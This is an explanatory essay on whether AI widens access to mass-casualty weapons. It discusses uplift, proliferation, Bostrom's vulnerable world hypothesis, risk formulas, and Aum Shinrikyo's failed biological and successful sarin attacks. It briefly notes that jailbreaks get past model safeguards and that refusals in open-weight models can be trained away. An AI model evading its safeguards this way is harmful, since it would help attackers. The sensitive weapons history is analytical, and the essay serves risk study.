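# AI-powered weapons, wider access to destructive capability, and catastrophic risk

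## What does the claim say, and what counts as an AI-powered weapon?

Armies build artificial intelligence (AI) into drones and other weapons, and people can ask a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, for help with the biology, chemistry or programming that a weapon might require. Many researchers and AI developers warn that these uses of AI will give more people the means of mass killing and so make catastrophe more likely. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a guide from the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, cites a 2023 survey in which 73% of the AI researchers asked felt "substantial" or "extreme" concern that AI would let dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. The survey did not separate researchers who thought this was likely from those who only thought it would be terrible, and a larger share (86%) worried about the spread of false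 information.

In its plainest form the claim has four steps:

1. AI makes some weapon easier to acquire.
2. That capability spreads beyond the few companies and governments that had it first.
3. Someone willing to cause mass death obtains it.
4. Nothing stops the attack.

The feared outcome requires all four steps, and each needs different evidence. A trial with volunteers can show whether AI helps a novice with laboratory work, but not whether any terrorist group wants to try. Someone can also fully accept the first step and still doubt the conclusion, because the capability may stay limited to a few people or groups, or police and health services may cope.

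Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey, set out several versions of the case as numbered premises in AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* (2024). One version concerns labour more than knowledge. Large projects have so far needed many people, which hinders any project that most people would refuse to join and some would report. If AI can do the work, a plot to kill on a vast scale needs very few people. Grace also lists objections, two of which apply to almost every weapon. The first is that the arguments identify an effect without giving its size. The second is that if AI helps attackers think, it should also help the people working on defences.

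### The terms behind each step

Researchers measure the first step as uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with AI than comparable people do with ordinary tools such as web search. The comparison group matters because much dangerous information is already public. The web mostly lacks tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to convey in writing. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, thinks much of the danger lies in AI filling this gap. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* compares the help he fears to technical support, in which a model would guide a person of average ability through a long process over weeks or months and fix problems along the way. If he is right, a test that only asks a model factual questions will miss most of what matters.

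Proliferation is the spread of a weapon, or of the ability to make it, to states or groups that lacked it. With AI, this may mean the spread of a file. Frontier models are the most capable models at any given time. Some are closed, so people can use them only through the developer's service. Others are open-weight, so anyone can download the model's parameters, run them and modify them. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, such as trained refusals, monitoring and account bans. The developer of a closed model can watch for abuse and cut a user off, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, and anyone who downloads it can try to train its refusals away.

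80,000 Hours considers it less likely that terrorists or rogue states would get AI capable of creating new weapons of mass destruction, because large companies and governments such as those of the United States and China will probably control it. Its guide also lists ways this control could fail: theft, open-weight release, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

A non-state actor is a person or group that acts without a government's authority, such as a terrorist group, a cartel or a lone attacker. The attempt rate is how often people try an attack, the success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and severity is how much harm a successful attack does. AI could change any of these. Uplift most directly raises the success rate, but it might also raise the attempt rate if people who would once have given up the idea now think they might succeed.

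Whether anything stops them depends partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology helps attackers more than defenders, given what each spends. The balance can differ by field. Amodei thinks attackers have the advantage in biology, because a disease spreads by itself while vaccination and treatment require people to organise quickly. He is more hopeful about computer security, where defenders might keep up with enough investment.

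### AI inside a weapon, and AI that helps someone make one

"AI-powered weapon" can mean a weapon that uses AI to find or attack its target. The clearest example is a drone that picks out a person and flies at them without a human choosing the target. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that such drones could kill on a mass scale. Drones now in combat are only partly autonomous. *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology*, by the writer Felix Choussat, describes how human pilots in Ukraine still fly most small attack drones, by radio or fibre-optic cable, and hand only the last leg of the flight to an AI targeting system.

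The phrase can also mean a weapon that AI helped someone to design, make or use. The weapon itself need not contain any AI. A pathogen that a novice produced with a chatbot's help, for example, would contain none. Bloomberg used the phrase in this sense in the headline *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023), for a story about AI making biological weapons easier to produce. Some cyberattacks are already real cases. Amodei writes that AI-led cyberattacks have taken place on a large scale, including for state espionage.

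Some weapons fit both senses. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks on its own, might search for a vulnerable server and break into it, both helping its user and finding the target. An engineer might use one AI model to write the targeting software for a drone that runs another model.

The distinction still matters for evidence and for policy. Success with drones at the front provides no evidence about whether a chatbot can teach laboratory skills. A government that wanted to slow the spread of self-targeting drones would focus on components, manufacturers and exports, while one worried about AI-assisted pathogens would focus on the models' safeguards and the companies that sell synthetic DNA.

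### A thousand deaths and a million

A mass-casualty attack kills hundreds or thousands of people, while a catastrophe kills at least a million. The hijackers of September 11, 2001 killed almost 3,000 people, so it would take more than three hundred attacks of that size to kill a million. The cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway injured hundreds of people and killed 14 by Amodei's count, too few deaths for a mass-casualty attack.

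With bombs, bullets and most drones, the death toll depends on how many the attackers can build and deliver. Killing ten times as many people takes roughly ten times as many weapons, which requires more money and helpers and gives the police more chances to notice. A contagious disease does not have this limit, because each victim can infect others. AI could therefore make attacks that kill hundreds considerably more common while leaving the chance of a million deaths almost unchanged. It could also raise the chance of a million deaths without making smaller attacks much more common, if it helped only a handful of people but the weapon was a contagious pathogen.

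Many writers on the subject use a threshold far higher than a million deaths. They are concerned with existential catastrophe, which Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, defines as humanity irreversibly losing its long-term potential, most obviously through extinction. 80,000 Hours, for example, judges that AI-enabled cyberwarfare is unlikely to threaten humanity's existence by itself. That may well be true, but it doesn't settle whether a cyberattack could kill a million people.

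### How the claim developed

The idea predates the present generation of AI. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000), chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, compared the weapons of the twentieth century with three technologies then emerging: genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He did not oppose technology in general. He wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and that chemical and biological programmes had tended to need large-scale activity. The new technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He thought self-replication increased the danger, because an engineered organism can multiply while a bomb explodes only once.

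Joy also saw that safety had depended partly on which people happened to have dangerous knowledge. He had been reading Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," he remarked. But Joy assumed that such knowledge would simply become available, and a quarter of a century later that assumption looks hasty. Reading published genomes has not given people a virologist's expertise. According to Amodei, advances in molecular biology have considerably lowered the barrier to biological weapons, but making one still takes an enormous amount of expertise. The modern claim is that AI will supply that expertise to people who lack it.

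Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project, brought AI into the argument in 2016 with *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He expected AI to speed up the development of other powerful technologies, which could become "an enormously powerful tool of authoritarians, terrorists, or other power-seeking individuals or institutions". His argument differs slightly from the four-step claim, because he was concerned more with how fast new technology would arrive than with how many people could use it, and his list begins with authoritarians. He thought the risks did not apply to the AI of the day, and he cautioned against letting misuse dominate thinking about AI any more than it should for other powerful technologies.

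The emphasis moved to access in July 2023, when Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might transform science and engineering but also "greatly widen the set of people who can wreak havoc". Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether its models could supply the harder steps in making a biological weapon, and found that they could supply some, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in all the missing pieces unless developers took precautions. Even if responsible companies behaved well, he said, bad actors might build such a model themselves, steal one, or adapt an open-source one.

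The two to three years ended in July 2026. Amodei had forecast a capability, conditional on weak precautions, so the absence of an attack does not refute him. The best evidence from near the end of that period is mixed. It comes from the February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of outside experts. According to its press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, several companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. That is a good deal weaker than finding that a model "fills in all the missing pieces". Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that the same experts found substantial uncertainty about how much AI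 raises the real-world risk, given the practical barriers to producing such weapons.

Amodei returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which has the fullest statement of the claim so far. The journalist Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei quotes Joy at length and argues that people able to release a plague usually have a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, and that very few of them want to kill strangers. AI could give their skill to someone who does, and "break the correlation between ability and motive". He concedes that people with the motive may lack the patience for months of work or find disease an unattractive weapon, and he doubts that an attack would come as soon as one became widely possible. But he considers this poor protection, because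 the motive has to appear only once among millions of people over several years. Amodei sells the technology he is warning about, which gives him unusual access to test results and a commercial interest in people's beliefs about how powerful it is.

Choussat has developed the argument furthest, in a series on the online forum LessWrong that begins with *AI and Cheap Weapons*. He argues that AI will help people design cheap and very lethal weapons, and that the AI that can do so will keep getting cheaper. Unless governments step in beforehand, he argues, these trends would "quickly democratize means of mass destruction". He expects AI to do more damage through weapons research than inside the weapons themselves. He also makes a useful distinction between weapons that depend mainly on expertise and those that depend on materials. Advice alone can bring someone much closer to a biological weapon,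 while the builder of a nuclear weapon still has to pay for enrichment and heavy industry. In a later post he calls the "vulnerable world hypothesis" likely correct. This is the idea that some technologies may give small groups immense destructive power without giving everyone else a matching defence. The series is mostly about what sufficiently capable AI could do, so how convincing it is depends on how far one trusts the extrapolation.

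### What the claim leaves out

In all four steps a human wants the deaths and the AI is a tool, so the claim excludes AI systems that pursue their own goals. Most of the writers above treat that danger separately. Karnofsky put it under "accident risks", and Amodei opens his discussion of destructive misuse by supposing that developers have already solved that problem. The International AI Safety Report, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, lists loss of control among malfunctions, apart from malicious use. Only Choussat counts an AI hostile to humanity among the possible users of the weapons he describes. Both dangers can involve the same weapon, but safeguards that stop a model from obeying a terrorist would not necessarily restrain a model acting on its own.

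The claim also excludes mistakes by armies that already hold weapons of mass destruction. Martin ranks war between states as the greatest misuse threat, ahead of the spread of weapons to small groups, though Martin says the ranking rests on initial intuition. In one of the routes to disaster Martin describes, an automated military system miscalculates and escalates a crisis nobody meant to start. No new group gains destructive capability in such a case, and limits on who may use a frontier model would not prevent it. 80,000 Hours points to the false alarms that nearly caused nuclear war in 1983, and adds that AI might make such errors rarer by helping states detect real launches.

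## Why would wider access raise the chance of catastrophe?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the "vulnerable world hypothesis", which Choussat thinks is likely correct. It gives a reason to expect disaster from wide access to a weapon even if nearly everyone with access is harmless.

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard came up with the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Turning the idea into a bomb required several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) starts with an alternative history in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough.

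Bostrom writes that we were lucky nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make. In his "easy nukes" scenario, they can be made from glass, metal and batteries. Szilard would want to keep this discovery secret, but he could not persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the US government banned research in nuclear physics, the students and professors it removed would wonder why, and some would guess right. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery independently. Governments could then try to confiscate the materials, but they could not rid a modern country of them. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, the survivors live without electricity or glass, under police raids and constant surveillance.

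Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and his hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one. More precisely, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people have the full range of human motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now more than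 a billion people, so a catastrophe that killed a million could still fall far short of his threshold. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Some of Bostrom's black ball scenarios involve a few powerful states with strong incentives to strike first, rather than wide access, and he names "vast swarms of killer drones" among the technologies that might create such incentives. When the danger comes from wide access, it depends on how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. Bostrom thinks most cities might well escape destruction if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build a small nuclear bomb. If such a team could instead make a pathogen in that time that killed billions from a single release, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years.

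### Why ordinary policing would not be enough

Bostrom expects that some small fraction of humanity would choose any given action, however cruel or self-defeating, out of hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity. He calls the people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them too the "apocalyptic residual". He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be more than 8,000 people worldwide. The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and he gives no data for it. He points out that malicious hackers already show a similar mix of motives, but accepts that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would break into a computer.

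Police forces rely heavily on deterrence, which has no effect on people who don't mind getting caught. They also regularly fail to prevent murders, even though states try hard to stop them. A society can live with that failure rate for murder, but it couldn't if each failure meant the destruction of a city.

Bostrom suggests that halving the number of such people, the "apocalyptic residual", would cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the technology will be. If one attacker could kill everyone, 4,000 would be as dangerous as 8,000, and if each could kill only a few people, even 8,000 would not devastate civilisation. Halving the number would matter only if the technology fell in the fairly narrow range where 8,000 attackers could devastate civilisation but 4,000 could not.

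Bostrom's own answer is that states would have to watch their citizens closely enough to stop anyone who began preparing such an attack. He sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a device that streams video and sound to AI systems, which alert human officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that it would cost around $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP. He admits that it could help despots protect themselves from rebellion, and he does not judge whether the protection against attacks would be worth it. The proposal is extreme, but it follows fairly directly from the premises. If one successful attack is intolerable and thousands of people might try, the police have to stop virtually all of them.

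### One success among many actors

Bostrom notes that when many actors each have some independent chance of doing something, the probability that somebody does it tends to one as their number grows. As a formula, the chance of at least one success in a year is

1 − (1 − p)^N

where N is the number of willing actors and p is each one's chance of succeeding that year. Each actor fails with probability 1 − p, so all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and whatever remains is the chance that at least one succeeds.

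The numbers in the following examples are invented, not estimates. If p is 0.001, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 1% with ten willing actors and 63% with a thousand.

That calculation assumes that the newcomers are as capable as the original ten. Suppose instead that each of the 990 newcomers has p = 0.00001, a hundredth of the original actors' probability. The total risk is then only about 2%, because small probabilities roughly add up and the newcomers together contribute about as much risk as the original ten. The hundredfold increase in actors has doubled the risk instead of multiplying it by more than sixty. So we can infer very little about the risk from just the number of people who can now ask an AI model for help. How competent the help makes them matters much more.

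N is also smaller than the number of people with access, because it includes only those who are willing. If one person in a million is willing and 10,000 people have the necessary skill, the expected number with both is 0.01, so probably nobody has both. If AI gives the skill to 100 million people, the expected number rises to 100. If skilled people are also less likely to be willing, as Amodei suspects, the overlap today is even smaller, and spreading the skill would increase it by a larger factor.

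Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson modelled attackers' competence in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), a paper on biological risk. They treated an attack as a chain of steps and assumed that a few actors are very powerful while most are weak. When an attack requires many steps, the likely perpetrator is a powerful actor. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

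Anything that removes steps from building a weapon, whether AI or a mail-order kit, shifts the danger towards novices. Suppose an expert gets through each step 90% of the time and a novice 50% of the time, and there are a hundred novices for every expert. With ten steps, the expert succeeds 35% of the time and each novice about 0.1% of the time, so the expert accounts for more than three times as many successes as all the novices together. With two steps, the novices account for about thirty times as many successes as the expert.

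Sandberg and Nelson also found that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit. An AI model that makes nine of ten steps easy but doesn't help with the hardest may barely change p. A later model that helps with that step could then raise p abruptly.

### When attackers are not independent

The formula treats each actor's chance of success as independent of everyone else's, but those chances would be correlated if people took their advice from the same few AI models. Suppose a thousand people follow one method, which has a 10% chance of working and a 90% chance of containing a flaw that defeats them all. If it works, each person has p = 0.01. The average p is still 0.001, but the chance of at least one success in the year falls from 63% to about 10%. If the method works, about ten people succeed in the same year, which would almost never happen with a thousand independent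 attackers. This correlation makes catastrophe less likely when one release of a contagious pathogen would be enough to cause it, but could make catastrophe more likely with weapons that each kill thousands, because reaching a million deaths then takes many successful attacks.

Copying begins only after somebody has succeeded. Bostrom expects that a single nuclear attack in his scenario would give everyone the idea. If a thousand people each have a 0.001% chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. If the first success showed the rest what worked and raised their chances to 0.1% each, the chance of at least one success the following year would be about 63%. Because copying cannot affect the chance of the first success, it adds little to the risk of catastrophe from a weapon that kills a million people at first use, but much more where the early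 attacks are small.

Better policing lowers p for every actor. With a thousand actors at p = 0.001, police who stopped half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed would cut the annual chance of catastrophe from 63% to 39%. Stopping 90% would cut it to just under 10%. Police would have to stop 99% to bring the risk back to the 1% that ten actors posed with no police. If the 990 newcomers are incompetent, stopping half of the attacks lowers the risk from 2% to 1%. Ordinary policing might cope with that case, so Bostrom's pessimism about policing depends on the newcomers being competent. Policing would probably also change after a first attack. Bostrom thinks the ruin of a few great cities would create strong public support for drastic measures, which would help prevent copycat attacks if they came quickly enough.

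### Attempt rate, success rate and severity

Nothing in the formula measures how many people a successful attack kills. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, include this in a decomposition that is standard in risk assessment:

Expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

If there are a hundred attempted attacks a year, 1% succeed, and each success kills a thousand people, the expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year. Doubling the number of attempts, the success rate, and the deaths per success would raise it eightfold, because the three factors multiply. But expected harm is an average, so it can be the same for frequent small attacks and rare huge ones. A one-in-a-thousand annual chance of an attack that kills a million people also comes to 1,000 expected deaths a year.

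Different kinds of AI help would affect different factors. Advice on planning could raise both the attempt rate and the success rate. Kempkey and colleagues point out that a bomb-making manual cannot answer questions, while a human mentor can but may be an informant. A chatbot can adapt its advice to the plotter's situation without anyone else learning of the plot. But the plotter still has to acquire materials, build a working weapon and use it undetected, so Kempkey and colleagues judge that planning help is unlikely to raise severity in the near term.

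AI agents could raise the success rate further by taking over some of the practical work. The paper cites laboratory systems that design chemical syntheses and run robotic equipment, and agents that break into computer networks with little human involvement. It rates agents as least capable at deployment, such as placing a device inside a secured building.

The paper mainly examines whether wars other than those between great powers make catastrophic terrorism worse. Fighters who learn to use a weapon in a war zone bring home tacit knowledge that can't be downloaded. Kempkey and colleagues expect this to raise the success rate but not the attempt rate, because training improves execution without supplying a motive. Severity would rise only if the fighters also brought home more destructive technology, such as AI-coordinated drone swarms. AI might also help separate groups find each other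 and combine their abilities, which could affect all three factors, but Kempkey and colleagues have low confidence in this because AI has not yet made any such cooperation possible.

AI would increase the severity of attacks most directly by helping people design more destructive weapons, and the main users of that help may not be novices. Amodei adds that people who already have expertise may become able to do damage on a larger scale. This could raise the chance of catastrophe more than a large increase in the number of incompetent attempts would.

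Kempkey and colleagues use the vocabulary of British intelligence assessments, in which terms such as "highly likely" stand for ranges of probability, but they apply it to the direction of a change and not to its size. A "highly likely" increase in the success rate could be from 1% to 1.1% or from 1% to 50%. Their judgements are also conditional on non-state actors getting hold of sufficiently capable AI, and they do not forecast when that will happen. Amodei does give a size, writing that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that AI models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several areas relevant to biological weapons. If that carried over to real attacks, tripling p from 0.001 to 0.003 for ten actors would raise the annual chance from 1% to 3%. That is a serious increase, but most of the rise to 63% in the earlier example came from adding 990 equally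 competent people.

### Would enough people try, and could they do it?

Very few people want mass death, and many violent people have narrower aims that a plague would not serve. Amodei replies that ideologically motivated terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, often put in a great deal of time and effort. He also fears that advances in biology could eventually allow attacks on people of a particular ancestry, which would attract attackers who have no wish to kill at random. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to the limits of technology and argues that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they had the means. The rarity of attacks does not by itself show how many people are willing, because attacks would be rare both if few people were willing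 and if many were willing but incapable. The difference would become visible only once capability spread. There is direct evidence of intent for some groups, including Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons.

People who want to cause mass death are rarely competent. Bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades, and Kempkey and colleagues note that they produced no surge in sophisticated attacks, because carrying out an attack was harder than reading about one. The usual reply is that AI models, unlike manuals, can troubleshoot. This is a good reason to expect some effect, but the evidence so far is thin. Plotters used AI in planning several attacks in 2025, with little sign that it gave them better results than older methods would have. The dispute is about whether the newcomers' p in the formula is closer to 0.00001 or to 0.001.

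States and organised groups also have a lot to lose. A government risks retaliation, and a terrorist group that depends on a local population for recruits, money and legitimacy risks losing all three if it kills indiscriminately. This is consistent with Bostrom's argument, which concerns people whom deterrence doesn't stop, including some organised groups. He thinks both Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda would probably have used the weapons they were seeking. With states, deterrence might add to the danger. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state had tried to develop a biological weapon that could threaten humanity's existence, but they warned that the logic of mutually assured destruction could give states a reason to do so.

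Some biosecurity specialists think the debate focuses too much on lone attackers. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes an article by Cassidy Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They call the field "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model" and say that this leaves states and terrorist groups dangerously under-examined. Their view fits Nelson's model with Sandberg, in which powerful actors are the likely culprits as long as an attack takes many difficult steps. If they are right, the more urgent problem may be AI that strengthens a few already capable organisations, which would raise p and severity but hardly change N.

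The economist Robin Hanson questions whether the trend exists. In a reply to Bostrom on the blog Overcoming Bias, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that people keep warning that small groups can do ever more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs or computer hacking, but that he has yet to see a data series showing any such trend. That is a fair challenge to anyone who says the world is already becoming steadily more vulnerable. It has less force against Bostrom, who is worried about a sudden discovery. In his scenario, the years before Szilard's walk would have shown no trend either. But a hypothesis that no amount of reassuring data could refute is a weak basis for measures as drastic as universal surveillance, and Hanson warns that extreme, unlikely cases tend to produce bad policy as well as bad law.

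## Who has tried to kill on a mass scale, and what stopped them?

Very few non-state actors have tried to kill thousands of people with biological or chemical weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, tried hardest. Its case is unusually well documented because the Japanese authorities let Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, interview members in prison, some of them on death row. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) used those interviews to reconstruct the cult's weapons programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington. The members were recalling events about 15 years old, so some details remain uncertain.

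### Aum Shinrikyo's turn to mass killing

Shoko Asahara, an acupuncturist, started the cult Aum Shinrikyo as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its membership in Japan at about 4,000 in 1989 and 10,000 in 1995, when it also had some two dozen properties and offices in three other countries. One of its leaders estimated its wealth at about $1.5 billion, and the cult spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons.

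Asahara first predicted an apocalypse that his followers could avert, then one that only they would survive, and finally decided that they should cause it. The violence also grew gradually. In 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret. The next year members killed the dead man's best friend, who was trying to leave the cult, and later a lawyer for members' families, along with the lawyer's wife and one-year-old son. Bleek thinks the shift to mass killing followed Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the cult spent millions and won hardly any votes.

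About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks. The ordinary members who staffed the weapons facilities often didn't know what they were helping to make. Each crime made it harder for the inner circle to leave, and Asahara pressured anyone who wavered. Danzig told VICE that Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor in the biological programme, felt anguish after taking part in the murder of the lawyer's family. Asahara locked him in a small cell for a month with videos of Asahara preaching, and Nakagawa said he never thought about the murders again. So at least part of the will to kill came from the organisation rather than the people who joined it.

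The Aum Shinrikyo cult tried to produce botulinum toxin in 1990, turned to anthrax in 1992, and went back to the toxin when that failed too. It released large quantities of what it had made near the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two US naval bases. No one is known to have fallen ill, including members who accidentally exposed themselves. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

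The cult had more success with sarin, a nerve agent. In June 1994, members released it in the city of Matsumoto to kill the judges in a property case against the cult. The wind shifted, and the judges survived but eight other people died, according to Fox News' *Study*, an article on the launch of Danzig's research. On March 20, 1995, members released sarin on five subway trains in Tokyo, killing 13 people and injuring more than 6,000. (Amodei's count of 14 deaths includes a woman who died in 2020, and some counts of the injured are lower, though still in the thousands.) The cult had learned that the police were about to raid its buildings, and it attacked to prevent the raid. It had also built a plant to make sarin by the tonne, but an accident had shut the plant down the previous summer. With a working plant and more time, the cult might have killed far more people.

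### Why the biological programme failed

Aum's biological programme was short of the right skills. Its head had studied veterinary medicine and then virology, but had little practical experience with bacteria. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig explained that trained chemists can largely follow a recipe, whereas biology takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria". Bleek thinks the cult probably never obtained a harmful organism, and that if it had, it would probably have failed at a later stage.

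Secrecy caused much of the skills shortage. Danzig and colleagues found that the cult kept the work among a few trusted leaders, which protected the secret but excluded most people who might have had the necessary skills. The cult also avoided legitimate suppliers, in case the police traced a purchase to it.

The cult's hierarchy and haste made things worse. Asahara set the priorities, often on a whim, and the cult moved on quickly when a project got difficult. It also pursued earthquake machines and land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium for a nuclear bomb. When members tested their supposed botulinum toxin on mice, the mice were unharmed. The cult's decision to release it anyway is hard to blame on a lack of expertise.

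The police did less than they could have. In 1990 they arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, and the cult, fearing a raid, dismantled its weapons facilities. It resumed weapons work in 1992. When neighbours complained in 1993 about a foul smell from one of its buildings, the police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack. Danzig and colleagues concluded that police pressure disrupted the programmes without deterring the cult.

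Analysts have drawn nearly opposite lessons from Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programmes. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) stresses that the cult failed despite impressive resources, dedicated staff and high motivation, which suggests that biological mass killing is very hard. Danzig emphasises the cult's persistence and compares terrorist weapons programmes to Russian roulette, in which a group can keep firing blanks until "one of the chambers turns out to be loaded". But his team also judges biological weapons much harder to make than chemical ones, with a rule of thumb that bomb makers need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. Bleek blames the cult's incompetence about as much as the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group might be more competent.

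So far, events have supported Rosenau's view. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after the Tokyo attack, several senior American public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause a "mass casualty event" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. No such attack has killed hundreds of people in the three decades since. Today's warnings could still be right, but anyone who makes them should be able to explain what has changed, and AI is the obvious candidate.

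### What more resources achieved

Aum tried to kill people with anthrax and failed. The Soviet Union had almost everything Aum lacked. It joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its own weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax accidentally escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

Even so, the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the Soviet programme, like those of the United States, Iraq and South Africa, cost an enormous amount and produced little of military use. Eukaryote Writes Blog, which summarises her book, gives secrecy as one reason, because it forced senior officials to take more of their subordinates' reports on trust. The blogger finds her conclusions tempting but did not check the facts behind them. Armies also want weapons that work quickly and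 spare their own side, and a pathogen that does neither could still kill a great many civilians. The Soviet case is therefore decent evidence that biological weapons are expensive and hard to manage, but weak evidence that they could not cause a catastrophe.

Islamic State had fewer scientists than the Soviet Union but far more people and territory than Aum. At its height it governed millions of people in Iraq and Syria. It made and used crude chemical weapons, but did nearly all of its killing with guns and explosives. It remains the deadliest terrorist organisation, with attacks in 15 countries in 2025, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026*. Al-Qaeda was interested in biological and nuclear weapons, but killed the most people with hijacked airliners. Groups this well organised can kill many people by familiar means, so they have less reason to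 risk years of work on a pathogen.

### Amateurs, experts or governments

Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* lists three possible sources of biological attack: biohackers (amateurs who do biology outside institutions), disgruntled postdocs and bad governments. In their model, an attack requires a chain of steps, and the likely culprit is a powerful actor unless there are few steps.

The previous section's invented example has one expert who passes each step 90% of the time and a hundred novices who each pass 50% of the time. At about eight steps, the expert and the novices as a group account for roughly equal numbers of successes. With more steps, the expert accounts for most of them.

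AI might improve the novices' odds at each step without reducing the number of steps. With ten steps, the expert starts well ahead. But if AI raised each novice's chance of success at each step from 50% to 60%, the hundred novices together could expect about 1.7 times as many successes as the expert, because the fairly small improvement compounds over ten steps. If AI gave the same help with nine of the steps but novices still passed the tenth only 1% of the time, together they could expect about 0.01 successes, against 0.35 for the expert.

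According to Montague (2023), Sandberg and Nelson conclude that graduate students and biohackers, as a class, make up most of the danger. In their model, that holds only when there are few steps. Montague points out that one step much harder than the rest could overturn the conclusion, and notes that Sandberg and Nelson acknowledged this weakness.

There are very few cases to check the model against. Bleek counts only two known attempts by non-state actors to make biological weapons and spread them through the air. One was Aum's, and the other was the anthrax letters mailed to American media offices and senators in 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, who died before any trial. If the FBI was right, one expert killed more people with a biological weapon than a cult with thousands of members did. The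 model predicts this, though two cases cannot confirm it. Ivins would also be an exception to Amodei's view that people with the ability to do this rarely have the motive.

### Who wants mass death

The Institute for Economics & Peace, a Sydney-based think tank, counted 5,582 deaths from terrorism in 2025, down 28% from the year before and the lowest number since its series began in 2007. The deadliest attack killed 120 people, and no other killed more than 100. At the 2025 rate, terrorists worldwide would need about 180 years to kill a million people.

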